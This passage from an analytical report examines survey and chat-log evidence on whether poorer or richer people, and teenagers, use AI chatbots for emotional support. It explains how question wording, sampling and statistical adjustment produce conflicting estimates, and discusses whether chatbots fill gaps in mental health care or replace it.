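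Pew's figures imply that Black teenagers had about three times the odds of White teenagers of using AI for emotional support, well above the November survey's odds ratio range of 0.40 to 1.55. Pew's figure is unadjusted and its respondents were younger on average, which may explain some of the difference. For teenagers, Pew's estimate deserves more weight because it includes 279 Black respondents, compared with 94 aged 12 to 21 in the November survey.

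Pew could have added most by reporting teenagers' use of AI for emotional support by household income, but its report gives no such figures. It does give figures by income for schoolwork and for what parents would allow. The sample included 300 teenagers from households with incomes below $30,000, 431 from households with $30,000 to $74,999, and 727 from households with at least $75,000.

| Household income | Teenagers who do all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots | Parents who would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from one |
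|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 20% | 30% |
| $30,000–74,999 | 15% | 16% |
| $75,000 and over | 7% | 18% |

Teenagers in poorer households rely more on chatbots for schoolwork, and the poorest parents are the most willing to let their teenagers turn to chatbots for comfort. Both results are consistent with poorer teenagers using chatbots more for emotional support, but neither measures that use. Higher-income parents were more likely to report that their teenager used chatbots at all, which suggests the opposite pattern.

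If teenagers' use of AI for emotional support differed as much by income as it does between Black and White teenagers, a survey with groups of this size would probably have shown the difference clearly. Pew may have checked and found no clear difference. But McClain and colleagues don't say so, and the missing income figure isn't evidence that income makes no difference.

### Financial strain and hunger

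Surgo Health, an American research company, asked more directly about hardship. It surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025, online and by telephone, in English and Spanish. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that young people were more likely to rely on AI for emotional or social support if they were under financial strain, faced discrimination, or had little support from family or community.

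Surgo divided its respondents into several types. The best-known result concerns the "emotionally entangled superusers", who make up 9% of young people who use AI. Those who reported being bullied were 3.6 times as likely to fall into this group. About a third of respondents were "thriving light touch pragmatists", who use AI but keep it at a distance, and one in five didn't use AI at all. Smaller groups included people who were optimistic, sceptical or fearful about AI.

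Researchers usually build such types by choosing a set of survey questions, grouping people who gave similar answers, and naming each group. MindSite News does not report which answers Surgo used, and the meaning of the association with bullying depends on them. If Surgo grouped people only by how they use AI, the association is a finding about who becomes attached. If it also used answers about distress, isolation or hardship, bullied youths would be more common in the group partly because of how Surgo defined it.

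The group is also small. About a fifth of the sample doesn't use AI, and 9% of the rest is a little under 100 people. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as the one for bullying, but too few to measure how the group varies across levels of financial strain. Although the group's name suggests emotional dependence, its members were grouped by similar answers rather than a clinical threshold, so some may just use chatbots a lot and feel warmly about them.

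Surgo also found that 18% of Black youths used AI for emotional support daily or weekly, compared with 6% of White youths. This agrees with McBain and colleagues' estimate for monthly use. Their sample included 16 Black users, and Surgo's result makes it less likely that their estimate was due to chance.

The strongest evidence on hardship comes from English schools. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) used the OxWell Student Survey, which pupils complete during the school day. Between February and May 2025, 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18 and mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, answered a question about where they had sought mental health support in the past year. AI platforms such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot were selected by 662 students (2.7%).

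The analysis uses food insecurity as its measure of deprivation and has no measure of household income or free school meals. Bignardi, Fazel and Blakemore describe the three questions that the 2023 wave of OxWell used to assess food insecurity in *The prevalence of food insecurity and its relationship with wellbeing*. Students who often experienced food insecurity had 1.87 times the odds of using AI for mental health support (1.18 to 2.85). If 2.5% of otherwise similar students with enough to eat used it, about 4.6% of those who often experienced food insecurity would, with a plausible range of 3% to 7%.

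That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for depression and anxiety, self-harm, loneliness, bullying, ethnicity, and parents' mental health and substance use. Hunger probably contributes to some of these problems, so the adjusted figure may understate its total effect, as with Ueda and colleagues' income estimates for adults.

Among the students who had used AI, deprivation was also associated with wanting additional mental health support. Those who sometimes experienced food insecurity had 2.6 times the odds of wanting this support, and those who often experienced it had 3.25 times the odds, though the second estimate is very uncertain (interval 1.06 to 12.28). Deprived students were no more or less likely than others to find AI helpful.

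The result for hunger has limits. Schools volunteered to take part, and nearly 8,000 of the 32,102 students who agreed to participate stopped before reaching the question about AI. The model did not adjust for school or area. If students in Liverpool went hungry more often and used AI more than students in Oxfordshire, for whatever reason, some of the difference in AI use between the two areas would appear as an effect of hunger. Food insecurity can also result from neglect in a home that has enough money.

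Ethnicity had larger effects than hunger. Asian students and students in the "other" ethnic group each had about 3.3 times the odds of White students. These differences don't show how results vary by income, because Asian families in England include some of the country's better-off groups and some of its poorest.

The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*, a survey of nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, found that a larger overall share, 25%, had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, reports a share of 38% among victims of serious violence, 44% among those who had committed it, and 23% among those with no such experience. Violence may be more common where families are poor, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of poverty.

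### How one survey finds 2.7% and another finds 33%

The largest international survey found a higher figure still. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Gault reports no results by family income.

Differences between the countries don't follow national wealth either. About 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI every day, for any purpose, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy.

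Most of the spread between the surveys comes from what they asked. The table orders them by the share who said yes.

| Survey | Ages | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 11–18 | Using AI as a source of mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 12–21 | Seeking advice or help from AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
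| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 12–21 | Ever asking for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | 13–17 | Using a chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| Gault, on Gallup | 15–22 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Gault, on Gallup | 15–22 | Asking AI for advice | 68% |

Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT what to do after her friends drop her from a group chat. Because she asked AI for advice while feeling sad, she counts as a user in Gallup's broadest figure and in both surveys by McBain and colleagues. She might tell Pew that she has received emotional support or advice from AI. The OxWell survey lists AI among options ranging from information websites to specialist mental health services, and she will not tick it if she doesn't think of the conversation as seeking mental health support.

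Okechukwu and colleagues give this as a reason why their estimate may be conservative. Many other surveys ask people what they use AI for, whereas OxWell asks where they found mental health support. The University of Oxford (2024) reported that only 27% of students in OxWell's 2023 wave had accessed any mental health support in the previous year, even though the question counted friends and family. Students who don't think of talking to a friend as support are unlikely to think of talking to a chatbot that way.

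McBain and colleagues avoided clinical language so that 12-year-olds would understand the question. Country and age may explain part of the difference between their first survey and OxWell. More than half of the English students were in the school years for ages 11 to 14, and the second American survey found the least use among those aged 12 to 14. Timing can't explain the difference, because OxWell and the first American survey both took place in early 2025.

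Wording explains less of the difference between the OxWell and Youth Endowment Fund results, since both surveys asked about mental health support in the past year. The Fund's respondents reported more support in general. Some 53% had used some form of online support, about twice the 27% of OxWell students who had reported support of any kind two years before the AI question. Even allowing for that, chatbots made up far more of the support in the Fund's survey. The 25% of its respondents who used chatbots is nearly half the share who used online support, while OxWell's 2.7% is about a tenth of the earlier 27%. Differences in who took part, or in how each questionnaire introduced chatbots, probably explain much of the rest.

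Percentages also depend on whether they are calculated among all teenagers or only those who use chatbots. Pew's 12% is a share of all teenagers, and the same answers amount to 18% of teenagers who use chatbots. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) cites a review in which estimates of emotional-support use range from 3% to 70% of AI users.

Small studies of volunteers widen the range further. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 40.4% of a sample of first-year applied psychology students had used chatbots for their mental health. More than half of those users were or had been in psychological treatment, so they were hardly typical of people their age.

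## Why the measured gradient changes with the method

Well-conducted surveys can reach opposite results about whether richer or poorer people use AI more for emotional support. Some surveys count all adults and others only chatbot users. They also control for different traits, and they measure social position and recruit participants differently. Some results that seem to conflict are compatible.

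### Two shares multiplied together

The share of a group that turns to chatbots for support equals the share that uses chatbots at all multiplied by the share of those users who seek support. Every number in this table is invented.

| | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Use a chatbot for anything | 40%: 400 | 65%: 650 |
| Of those users, seek support | 30%: 120 | 18%: 117 |
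| Seek support, as a share of all adults | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Three studies would all be correct yet find different gradients. A survey of chatbot users would find that 30% of poorer users seek support, against 18% of richer users. A survey of all adults would find almost no difference, and a study of adoption would find that richer people are much more likely to use chatbots.

A company designing safeguards needs the figures for users, because they are the people its product can help or harm. A health department estimating how many residents confide in chatbots needs the figures for all adults. Among the surveys of adults, KFF sampled all adults, the Imagining the Digital Future Center sampled internet users, and the Israeli survey included only people who already used generative AI. Leaving out people who are offline removes non-users, and if they are mostly poor, this raises the poorer group's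 apparent rate of use.

The comparison can also change as chatbot use spreads. If use in the invented poorer group rose to 65% and 30% of users still sought support, 19.5% of all poorer adults would do so. A gradient would appear even though no existing user had changed their habits. But the newcomers might behave differently, because the poorer people who adopted chatbots early may have had the most pressing reasons to use them.

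### Adoption favours the better off

Real data on adoption resemble the second row of the table. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a survey of US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, in which 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, compared with 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults. The share was 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with a high school education or less.

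These figures cover health in general, so they are not evidence about emotional support, but they show how much adoption can matter. In February, Gottfried and colleagues had found that chatbot use for any purpose also rose with income. Dividing the June figures by the February ones suggests that about 68%, 67% and 73% of chatbot users in the three income tiers used chatbots for health. These percentages are rough because the surveys were four months apart, but they are similar enough to suggest that most of the income gap in health use comes from who uses chatbots at all.

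The gap in adoption may be growing. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used Comscore browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. Comscore measures online audiences and also records each household's income. High-income households took up ChatGPT faster than low-income ones, and the gap widened over the period.

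Blank and colleagues could not see AI use on phones. If poorer households more often go online only by phone, the records overstate the income gap. The researchers also could not read the chats, so they inferred the purpose of each ChatGPT visit from the websites a household had open shortly before and after. They found that visits clustered around productive tasks such as education and job searches. But someone who used ChatGPT to talk about a divorce might not have opened any websites that showed the purpose of the visit.

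The international figures seem to show the opposite, but they measure relative growth, which can be fast while a gap widens. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. If use rose from 1% to 5% of people in one country and from 20% to 40% in another, it would have grown fivefold in the first and twofold in the second, but the gap would have widened from 19 to 35 percentage points. Growth figures for whole countries also can't show whether the new users are a country's richer or poorer residents.

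### Which differences to hold constant

KFF warns that age, ethnicity and insurance are related. Age confounds a comparison of insured and uninsured adults because it affects both whether people have insurance and whether they use a chatbot. A researcher who wants to know how lacking insurance affects chatbot use should compare people of the same age.

Distress is harder to handle because it may be one of the ways that poverty leads people to chatbots. Low pay can leave someone behind on rent, too worried to sleep, and talking to a chatbot at night. Low-paid jobs can also come without insurance, leaving people unable to afford a therapist, while the chatbot is free. Holding distress and insurance constant means comparing poorer and richer people who are equally worried and equally well insured, which removes both routes from the result, a problem called over-adjustment.

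In the invented survey below, distressed people use chatbots for support at the same rate at every income level, but a larger share of poorer people are distressed.

| | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Not distressed | 60 of 600 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Everyone | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.3, and the odds ratio adjusted for distress is exactly 1. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier invented survey, where age explained the whole insurance gap, but the interpretation is different because poverty can cause distress, whereas lacking insurance can't change someone's age. If poverty caused the distress here, the four-point gap is a real effect of poverty, and adjusting for distress removes it. If the distress came first and led people to lose their jobs, the adjusted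 figure is the better answer. The table would look the same in both cases, so a researcher needs other evidence to decide between them.

Over-adjustment can also hide a reason poorer people use AI less. Ueda and colleagues adjusted for past and current counselling, and people in counselling had 2.1 times the odds of using AI weekly compared with people who had never had counselling. If better-off people can afford counselling more easily, and counselling makes people more willing to discuss their feelings with AI, this adjustment hides some of the extra use among the rich. Adjusting for employment has a similar effect, because people outside the labour force used AI less and probably had lower incomes. The adjusted odds ratio of 1.0 between the poorest and richest groups could therefore contain several effects that cancel out.

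Over-adjustment probably isn't hiding a large income gradient in this sample, though the published counts allow only a partial check. Of the 638 people who used AI weekly for mental health concerns, 511 had seen a mental health professional at some time, and Ueda and colleagues break down these 511 by income. They made up 26% of all respondents with incomes under $40,000, 33% of those with $40,000 to $74,000, 25% of those with $75,000 to $124,000, and 28% of those with higher incomes. These unadjusted figures show no steady gradient either. The remaining fifth of users, who had never seen a professional, could be poorer on average.

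Whether to hold a trait constant depends on the question. A study of income should usually hold race constant, because discrimination can affect both pay and access to care, but a study of the total effect of race should not hold income constant, because lower pay due to discrimination is part of that effect. It is most informative to publish two estimates, one adjusted only for traits such as age, sex and race, and another that also adjusts for distress, insurance and access to care. The difference between them is a rough estimate of how much of the gradient arises through those three added factors.

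### Income and the ladder

Use rises most steeply with social position in the seven-country survey, which measured position with the MacArthur ladder. The survey of Americans, which used income, found no rise. This may be partly because the ladder also reflects respect and influence. Suppose a pastor and a night-shift warehouse worker both earn $45,000, but the pastor chooses the eighth rung and the worker the third. If confident, well-connected people are more willing to try a chatbot for support, use will rise with each rung but not necessarily with income, because the pastor and the worker are in the same bracket.

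The choice between income and rung can't be the whole explanation, because both research teams also recorded education, and their results conflict there too. Use rose steeply with education in the seven-country survey, but Ueda and colleagues found no clear difference between people with and without a degree. The rest of the disagreement must come from other differences between the surveys, such as which countries they covered, how they recruited participants, or that only the American team adjusted for age. A survey that asked the same people for both their income and their rung would show how much the choice of measure matters.

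### What an interval around 1 leaves open

The confidence interval shows how large a difference a study could have missed, even when the odds ratio is close to 1 and, as often happens, is reported as "no difference". In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, the interval for the poorest and richest groups was 0.70 to 1.45, so there could be a moderate difference in either direction.

The interval excludes 2.6, the odds ratio between KFF's uninsured and insured adults. The two surveys could both be right, because one compares income groups and the other compares insurance groups. Many people with low incomes have insurance, so even a large difference in use between uninsured and insured adults produces only a small difference between income groups. Suppose that a quarter of low-income adults and 3% of high-income adults are uninsured, and that income affects use only through insurance. At KFF's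 rates of 30% for the uninsured and 14% for the insured, 18.0% of the low-income group and 14.5% of the high-income group would use AI for mental health advice. The odds ratio between them would be about 1.3, which lies inside the interval.

Detecting a difference of that size takes a large sample. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 12% in one group and 16% in the other, a survey would need about 1,200 people in each group, and more if the responses are weighted. The gap between 14% and 30% takes only about 100 people in each group. The KFF poll, with perhaps 170 uninsured respondents, could detect a large gap between insured and uninsured people but might have missed a moderate one.

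About 50 of those uninsured people would have used AI for mental health advice, too few for detailed comparisons. If the uninsured respondents were spread evenly over three age bands, each band would contain fewer than 60 people and have a margin of error of roughly 15 points. A precise age-adjusted estimate would require combining several polls or recruiting more uninsured people. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents, because precision increases with the square root of the sample size.

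### Paid online panels

Paid online panels tend to overestimate rare behaviours, partly because some members click through without reading. Suppose 4% of respondents do this and half of them choose "yes". Their answers add two percentage points to the true "yes" answers from the other 96%. A behaviour with a true rate of 40% would then be measured at 40.4%, but one with a true rate of 2% would be measured at 3.9%, almost double.

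Careless answers also make gradients in rare behaviours look smaller. If 3% of poorer people and 1% of richer people truly depended on a chatbot, the same survey would report 4.9% and 3.0%, reducing the ratio between the groups from 3 to about 1.6.

Carelessness of this kind probably had little effect on the survey by Ueda and colleagues. Only 5 of the 1,805 respondents finished in under a minute, and 11 gave the same answer to every item on the attitude scales. Selection is a bigger concern, because the invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health, without mentioning AI, and 70% of participants had seen a mental health professional at some time. Ueda and colleagues acknowledge that panel members may differ from the public in their history of seeking help. People who have never been able to get care, whose reliance on chatbots would be of most interest here, may be rare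 in such a sample.

Panels can also hide the income gap in adoption, because even their low-income members are used to being online. If nearly everyone on a panel uses chatbots, the survey in effect measures how many chatbot users seek emotional support from them, rather than how many adults do. Equal rates across incomes on the panel would then imply that poorer people nationally are less likely to use chatbots for support, because fewer of them use chatbots at all.

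Recruitment also affects the overall figures. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites one survey in which 24% of US adults had used these tools for mental health support, and another in which nearly 49% of people with an ongoing psychological condition had.

### What usage logs count

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Usage logs avoid that problem because they record what people typed. The best-known log study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), whose team included OpenAI staff. The researchers used a language model to sort messages by topic without any person reading them. According to a summary in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were for games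 and role-play.

The 1.9% figure is compatible with Pew's finding that 20% of chatbot users had ever sought emotional support, because a small share of messages can come from a large share of users. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. Of those messages, 1.9% is roughly 340 million a week, or one per user every two weeks. If a fifth of users sent all of them, each would send two or three a week. The log figure alone doesn't show how many people sent these messages.

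Anthropic has published two studies of its chatbot Claude, using automated tools that report only grouped results. One of them, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), examined about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning that the user had an emotional or psychological need, such as for relationship advice, coaching, counselling or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

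Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported a share of about 6%, but it counted people asking what they should do in their own lives, including questions about careers and money. It also took only one conversation from each user, so heavy users counted no more than anyone else. Because of these differences from the earlier study, the higher share does not show that emotional use doubled. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample.

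Researchers outside the companies can ask users to donate their chat histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In every country, the share of conversations in which users were expressing themselves rose over three years from a few percent to about a fifth or more.

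The "expressing" category is only a loose measure of emotional support. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which uses the same scheme, defines it as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. It would include a complaint about a football result but exclude a request for advice after a break-up, which would count as "asking".

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked donated chats to a depression questionnaire. The 766 participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Among the 195 whose scores indicated at least moderate symptoms, an average of 5.7% of each person's conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% among the others. Averaging by person keeps a few heavy users from dominating the result.

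| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Conversations driven by emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Mental health conversations, averaged by person | 3.1% with few symptoms, 5.7% with more |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Conversations seeking personal guidance, one per user | About 6% |
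| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Conversations in which users express themselves | About 20% or more |

### Logs and social position

These studies provide little information about social position, and the closest link is to education. Chatterji and colleagues matched a sample of users to employment and education records inside a secure system that released only grouped results. They found that educated users in highly paid professions used ChatGPT more for work. According to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economics blog post about the study, work made up 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with graduate education. Adjusting for other characteristics roughly halved the differences.

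A larger share of messages unrelated to work doesn't mean that less educated users confide in ChatGPT more, because those messages include recipes, homework and travel plans. Shares can also mislead because they depend on what else a person uses the chatbot for. If two people each send ten messages a week about their feelings, and one of them also sends ninety about work, feelings make up a tenth of that person's messages and all of the other's.

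Researchers can also infer education from how people write. Carrigan, in *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations*, quotes an Anthropic paper in which people who had used Claude for at least six months had 10% fewer personal conversations and wrote messages reflecting a 6% higher level of education. Such estimates depend partly on the task, since a graduate asking how to cope with a bad day may write as simply as anyone else.

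Data on places are no more conclusive. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports nearly 600,000 health messages a week from underserved rural communities in the United States. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* defines these as places more than a 30-minute drive from a general or children's hospital. That distance measures access to care rather than wealth, and some remote places are wealthy. Without the number of people or ChatGPT users in those places, the total also can't show whether use there is higher or lower than elsewhere.

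The data OpenAI regularly publishes, updated in October 2026, are broken down by age, by whether users' names are typically masculine or feminine, and by region, but not by income or education. OpenAI (2026) also excludes users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of having their chats used for training, and it withholds results for small groups. People who discuss painful subjects may be more likely than others to opt out, so the data may underrepresent them.

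In Anthropic's 2026 study, some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. This is direct evidence that lack of money brings some people to a chatbot, but Anthropic does not report how many, and others with the same reason may never mention it.

None of these results shows whether poorer users seek comfort from chatbots more often than richer ones, and outside researchers can't easily find out from company data. When Anthropic let three research groups use its logs to study their own questions in 2026, the groups received aggregated results without user identifiers, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, so they could not have matched chats to a survey about income.

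Donated chat histories are more promising. Sehgal and colleagues matched chats to a depression questionnaire, and a similar study could add questions about income, insurance and access to care. Its results would still depend on who agreed to take part. People with the most private conversations may refuse to share them, and payment may persuade poorer people more easily than richer ones. If so, poorer participants would donate more of the intimate conversations that richer people withheld, and the study could find a gradient that does not exist.

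## Whether chatbots fill a gap in care, replace care or add to it

Whether a chatbot helps or harms someone depends partly on what they would have done without it. A mediocre chatbot may benefit someone who has no other help but harm someone who gives up a good therapist to use it. If people with little money more often lack other help, they could gain the most from chatbots even while facing the most risk.

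### Three cases

The same conversation with a chatbot about dreading work can fill a gap in care, add to care or replace it. It fills a gap for a warehouse worker on night shifts who can't afford a therapist and would otherwise have lain awake. It adds to care for a salaried analyst who talks to the chatbot between therapy appointments, and replaces care for a teacher who has cancelled therapy because the chatbot is free.

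The figures below are invented. In this example, the chatbot alone lowers a person's score on a depression scale by 2 points, a therapist alone lowers it by 5, and the two together lower it by 6.

| Case | Fall in score without the chatbot | Fall in score with it | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills a gap (worker) | 0 | 2 | 2 points better |
| Replaces care (teacher) | 5 | 2 | 3 points worse |
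| Adds to care (analyst) | 5 | 6 | 1 point better |

The average effect on a group depends on how common each case is. If the chatbot fills a gap for 70 of 100 poorer users, replaces care for 10 and adds to care for 20, they improve by an extra 1.3 points on average. If it fills a gap for 40, replaces care for 50 and adds to care for 10, they end up 0.6 points worse off on average, even though the conversations are the same in both examples.

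Whether a chatbot fills a gap in care, replaces care or adds to it can change even if the person keeps using it the same way. If an uninsured worker who talks to a chatbot every night gets insurance that covers therapy but never books an appointment because the chats feel like enough, the chatbot has begun to replace care. Replacing care isn't always a loss, since a therapist may be unhelpful or the fees may be putting the person in debt.

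A chatbot can also replace a conversation with a friend or relative. When Ueda and colleagues asked US adults under 50 to choose up to three sources of help they usually turned to, 60% chose family, 58% chose friends and 19% chose generative AI, while 13% said they usually turned to no one. Most research on replacement concerns professional care, so it misses any conversations with friends and family that chatbots replace.

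### Cost as a reason for turning to AI

Two American polls asked people why they had used AI for health advice, and poorer users cited cost more often in both. KFF asked people who had used it in the past year. Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with ageing and the cost of healthcare, surveyed 5,660 adults between October and December 2025 and asked about the past 30 days. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports Gallup's results by income.

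| Reason for using AI for health advice | Poorer users | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| KFF: could not afford a provider (a "major reason") | 32% (income under $40,000) | 19% of all users |
| KFF: no regular provider or no appointment (a "major reason") | About 25% (income under $40,000) | 18% of all users |
| Gallup: unable to pay for a doctor's visit | 32% (income under $24,000) | 2% (income $180,000 and over) |

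KFF's comparison of poorer users with all users understates the income gap, because the poorer users are counted in both groups. If a third of users had incomes under $40,000, about 12% or 13% of those with higher incomes would have cited cost. The estimate for poorer users is rough, since KFF interviewed only 458 people who had used AI for health. Age also accounts for some of the difference, since younger adults tend to have lower incomes and cost was a major reason for 29% of users under 30, compared with 12% of those aged 50 and over.

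All the figures in the table cover physical and mental health together. Only 24% of recent users in the Gallup poll had asked about mental health or emotional concerns, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), so the answers about cost come mostly from people with questions about topics such as symptoms, diet and medication. Cost may matter more for mental health, because uninsured adults in KFF's poll used AI more than insured adults did for mental health advice but not for physical health advice. Refoua and colleagues cite a survey on mental health support in which 90% of users gave accessibility as a reason, 70% low or no cost, and 47% less stigma, but they don't break the results down by income.

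These percentages also describe only people who already use AI for health, who made up 28% of lower-income adults and 48% of upper-income adults in Pew Research Center's June survey. Multiplying those shares by Gallup's suggests that about 9% of poorer adults and 1% of richer ones have turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor. These estimates are rough because the two organisations used different income brackets and periods, but the income gap in turning to AI because of cost is large enough to outweigh the gap in using AI for health at all.

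Of the AI users Gallup surveyed, 14% said they could not pay for a visit, which suggests that AI is filling a gap in care. But 27% said they did not want to pay, which fits replacement better, because some of them could have afforded a visit. Users could give several reasons, and the most common had little to do with money. West Health reports that 71% wanted answers quickly, 42% wanted help outside business hours, and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

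Cost also leads some people to use social media for health information. In a June 2026 KFF poll, 17% of people who used social media this way gave cost or the lack of a regular provider as a major reason, as did a third of those who were uninsured. If AI tools disappeared, some people who can't afford a doctor would presumably go back to social media or search engines rather than use nothing.

People can go without care for reasons other than money. Iraola Iribarren's *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support* describes a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos. Of the people who were struggling, 43% had received no professional help in the past 12 months. More than a quarter saw no need for medical attention, so cheaper therapy alone would not have reached them.

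### Changes in visits to professionals

Ueda and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether chatbots replace care. They asked 511 people who used AI weekly for mental health concerns and had seen a mental health professional at some point whether their visits had changed since they started using AI.

| Group | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
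| Income under $40,000 | 115 | 25.2% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| $40,000–74,000 | 190 | 29.5% | 56.3% | 14.2% |
| $75,000–124,000 | 95 | 33.7% | 53.7% | 12.6% |
| $125,000 and over | 76 | 22.4% | 59.2% | 18.4% |
| No college degree | 198 | 32.3% | 56.1% | 11.6% |
| College degree | 313 | 25.9% | 58.1% | 16.0% |
| No friend to confide in | 66 | 36.4% | 59.1% | 4.5% |
| At least one | 445 | 27.2% | 57.1% | 15.7% |
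| In counselling now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In counselling only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

The share of people reporting fewer visits does not rise or fall steadily with income. It was 3 percentage points higher in the poorest group than in the richest, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. It was also 6 points higher among people without a degree than among graduates, a difference that is also within the margin of error.

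Only 3 of the 66 people with no friend to confide in reported more visits, compared with about one in six of the others. This could mean that AI seldom leads isolated people to professional help, but the group is small, the figures are unadjusted, and with so many comparisons, one can stand out by chance.

None of these figures shows that AI caused the change. People whose therapy has recently ended will report fewer visits whether or not they use AI, and 118 of the 145 people who went less often were no longer in counselling. Ueda and colleagues had no comparison group of former patients who didn't use AI. If 30% of such people had also cut back over the same period, the 28.4% would not be evidence that AI had replaced care.

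Losing professional care can also lead people to use chatbots more. A man who loses his job and the insurance that came with it might stop therapy and then start talking to a chatbot every night. In the survey he would count as a heavy user who sees a professional less often, although the chatbot filled a gap left by the lost insurance. That sequence could explain part of the high figure for heavy users. People may also misremember how often they saw a professional or when they first used AI for emotional support.

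The question also could not measure replacement among the remaining 127 weekly users, who had never seen a professional and so had no visits to reduce. Some had probably never been able to afford one, while others might have booked a first appointment if they had not had a chatbot.

Ueda and colleagues found that chatbot users thought no less of therapists than non-users did, which is some evidence that chatbots are not turning people against therapists. Heavy users rated AI about as highly as human professionals for general mental health concerns, but this was because they had a higher opinion of AI, not a lower opinion of professionals.

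Experiments can establish cause more firmly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with an AI or a human partner and rated the support they received. The main conclusion was that receiving support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. This shift is a plausible first step towards replacing care, but it does not show that people cancel appointments.

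### Whether users go on to see someone

KFF asked whether people had followed up with a professional after consulting AI. Of the 234 people who had used it for mental health, 42% later saw a mental health professional, with a margin of error of 8 points. Among those who had used it for physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider.

KFF also found that 16% of all adults under 30 had used AI for mental health advice and had not followed up, more than twice the share among people aged 50 and over. This mostly reflects how many young adults use AI for mental health. Since 28% had done so, about 43% of young users must have followed up, almost exactly the rate for users of all ages.

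The 58% who did not follow up may include people who only wanted a breathing exercise before an exam, people who looked for a therapist and found none they could afford, and people who dropped a plan to see someone because the chatbot was comforting. KFF broke down follow-up by age but not by income or insurance, so its results don't show whether poorer users are more often unable to find care.

Gallup came closer to asking what people would have done without AI. In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked whether respondents had skipped a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information from AI, and 14% of recent users said they had. The figure again covers all health care, and a skipped visit for a mild cold may be no loss.

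West Health says another 84% of users still saw a provider. If these are the people who answered no, they probably include some who had no visit to skip. West Health also estimates that the 14% represent about 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million Americans it says have used AI for health is only about 9 million. The estimate apparently uses a broader count of users.

### What trials show about benefit

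A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot causes improvement, but only relative to what the control group receives. Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list tests whether it fills a gap in care, and comparing it with human therapy tests whether it can replace that care. To test whether it adds to care, researchers would have to give all participants therapy and only some of them a chatbot.

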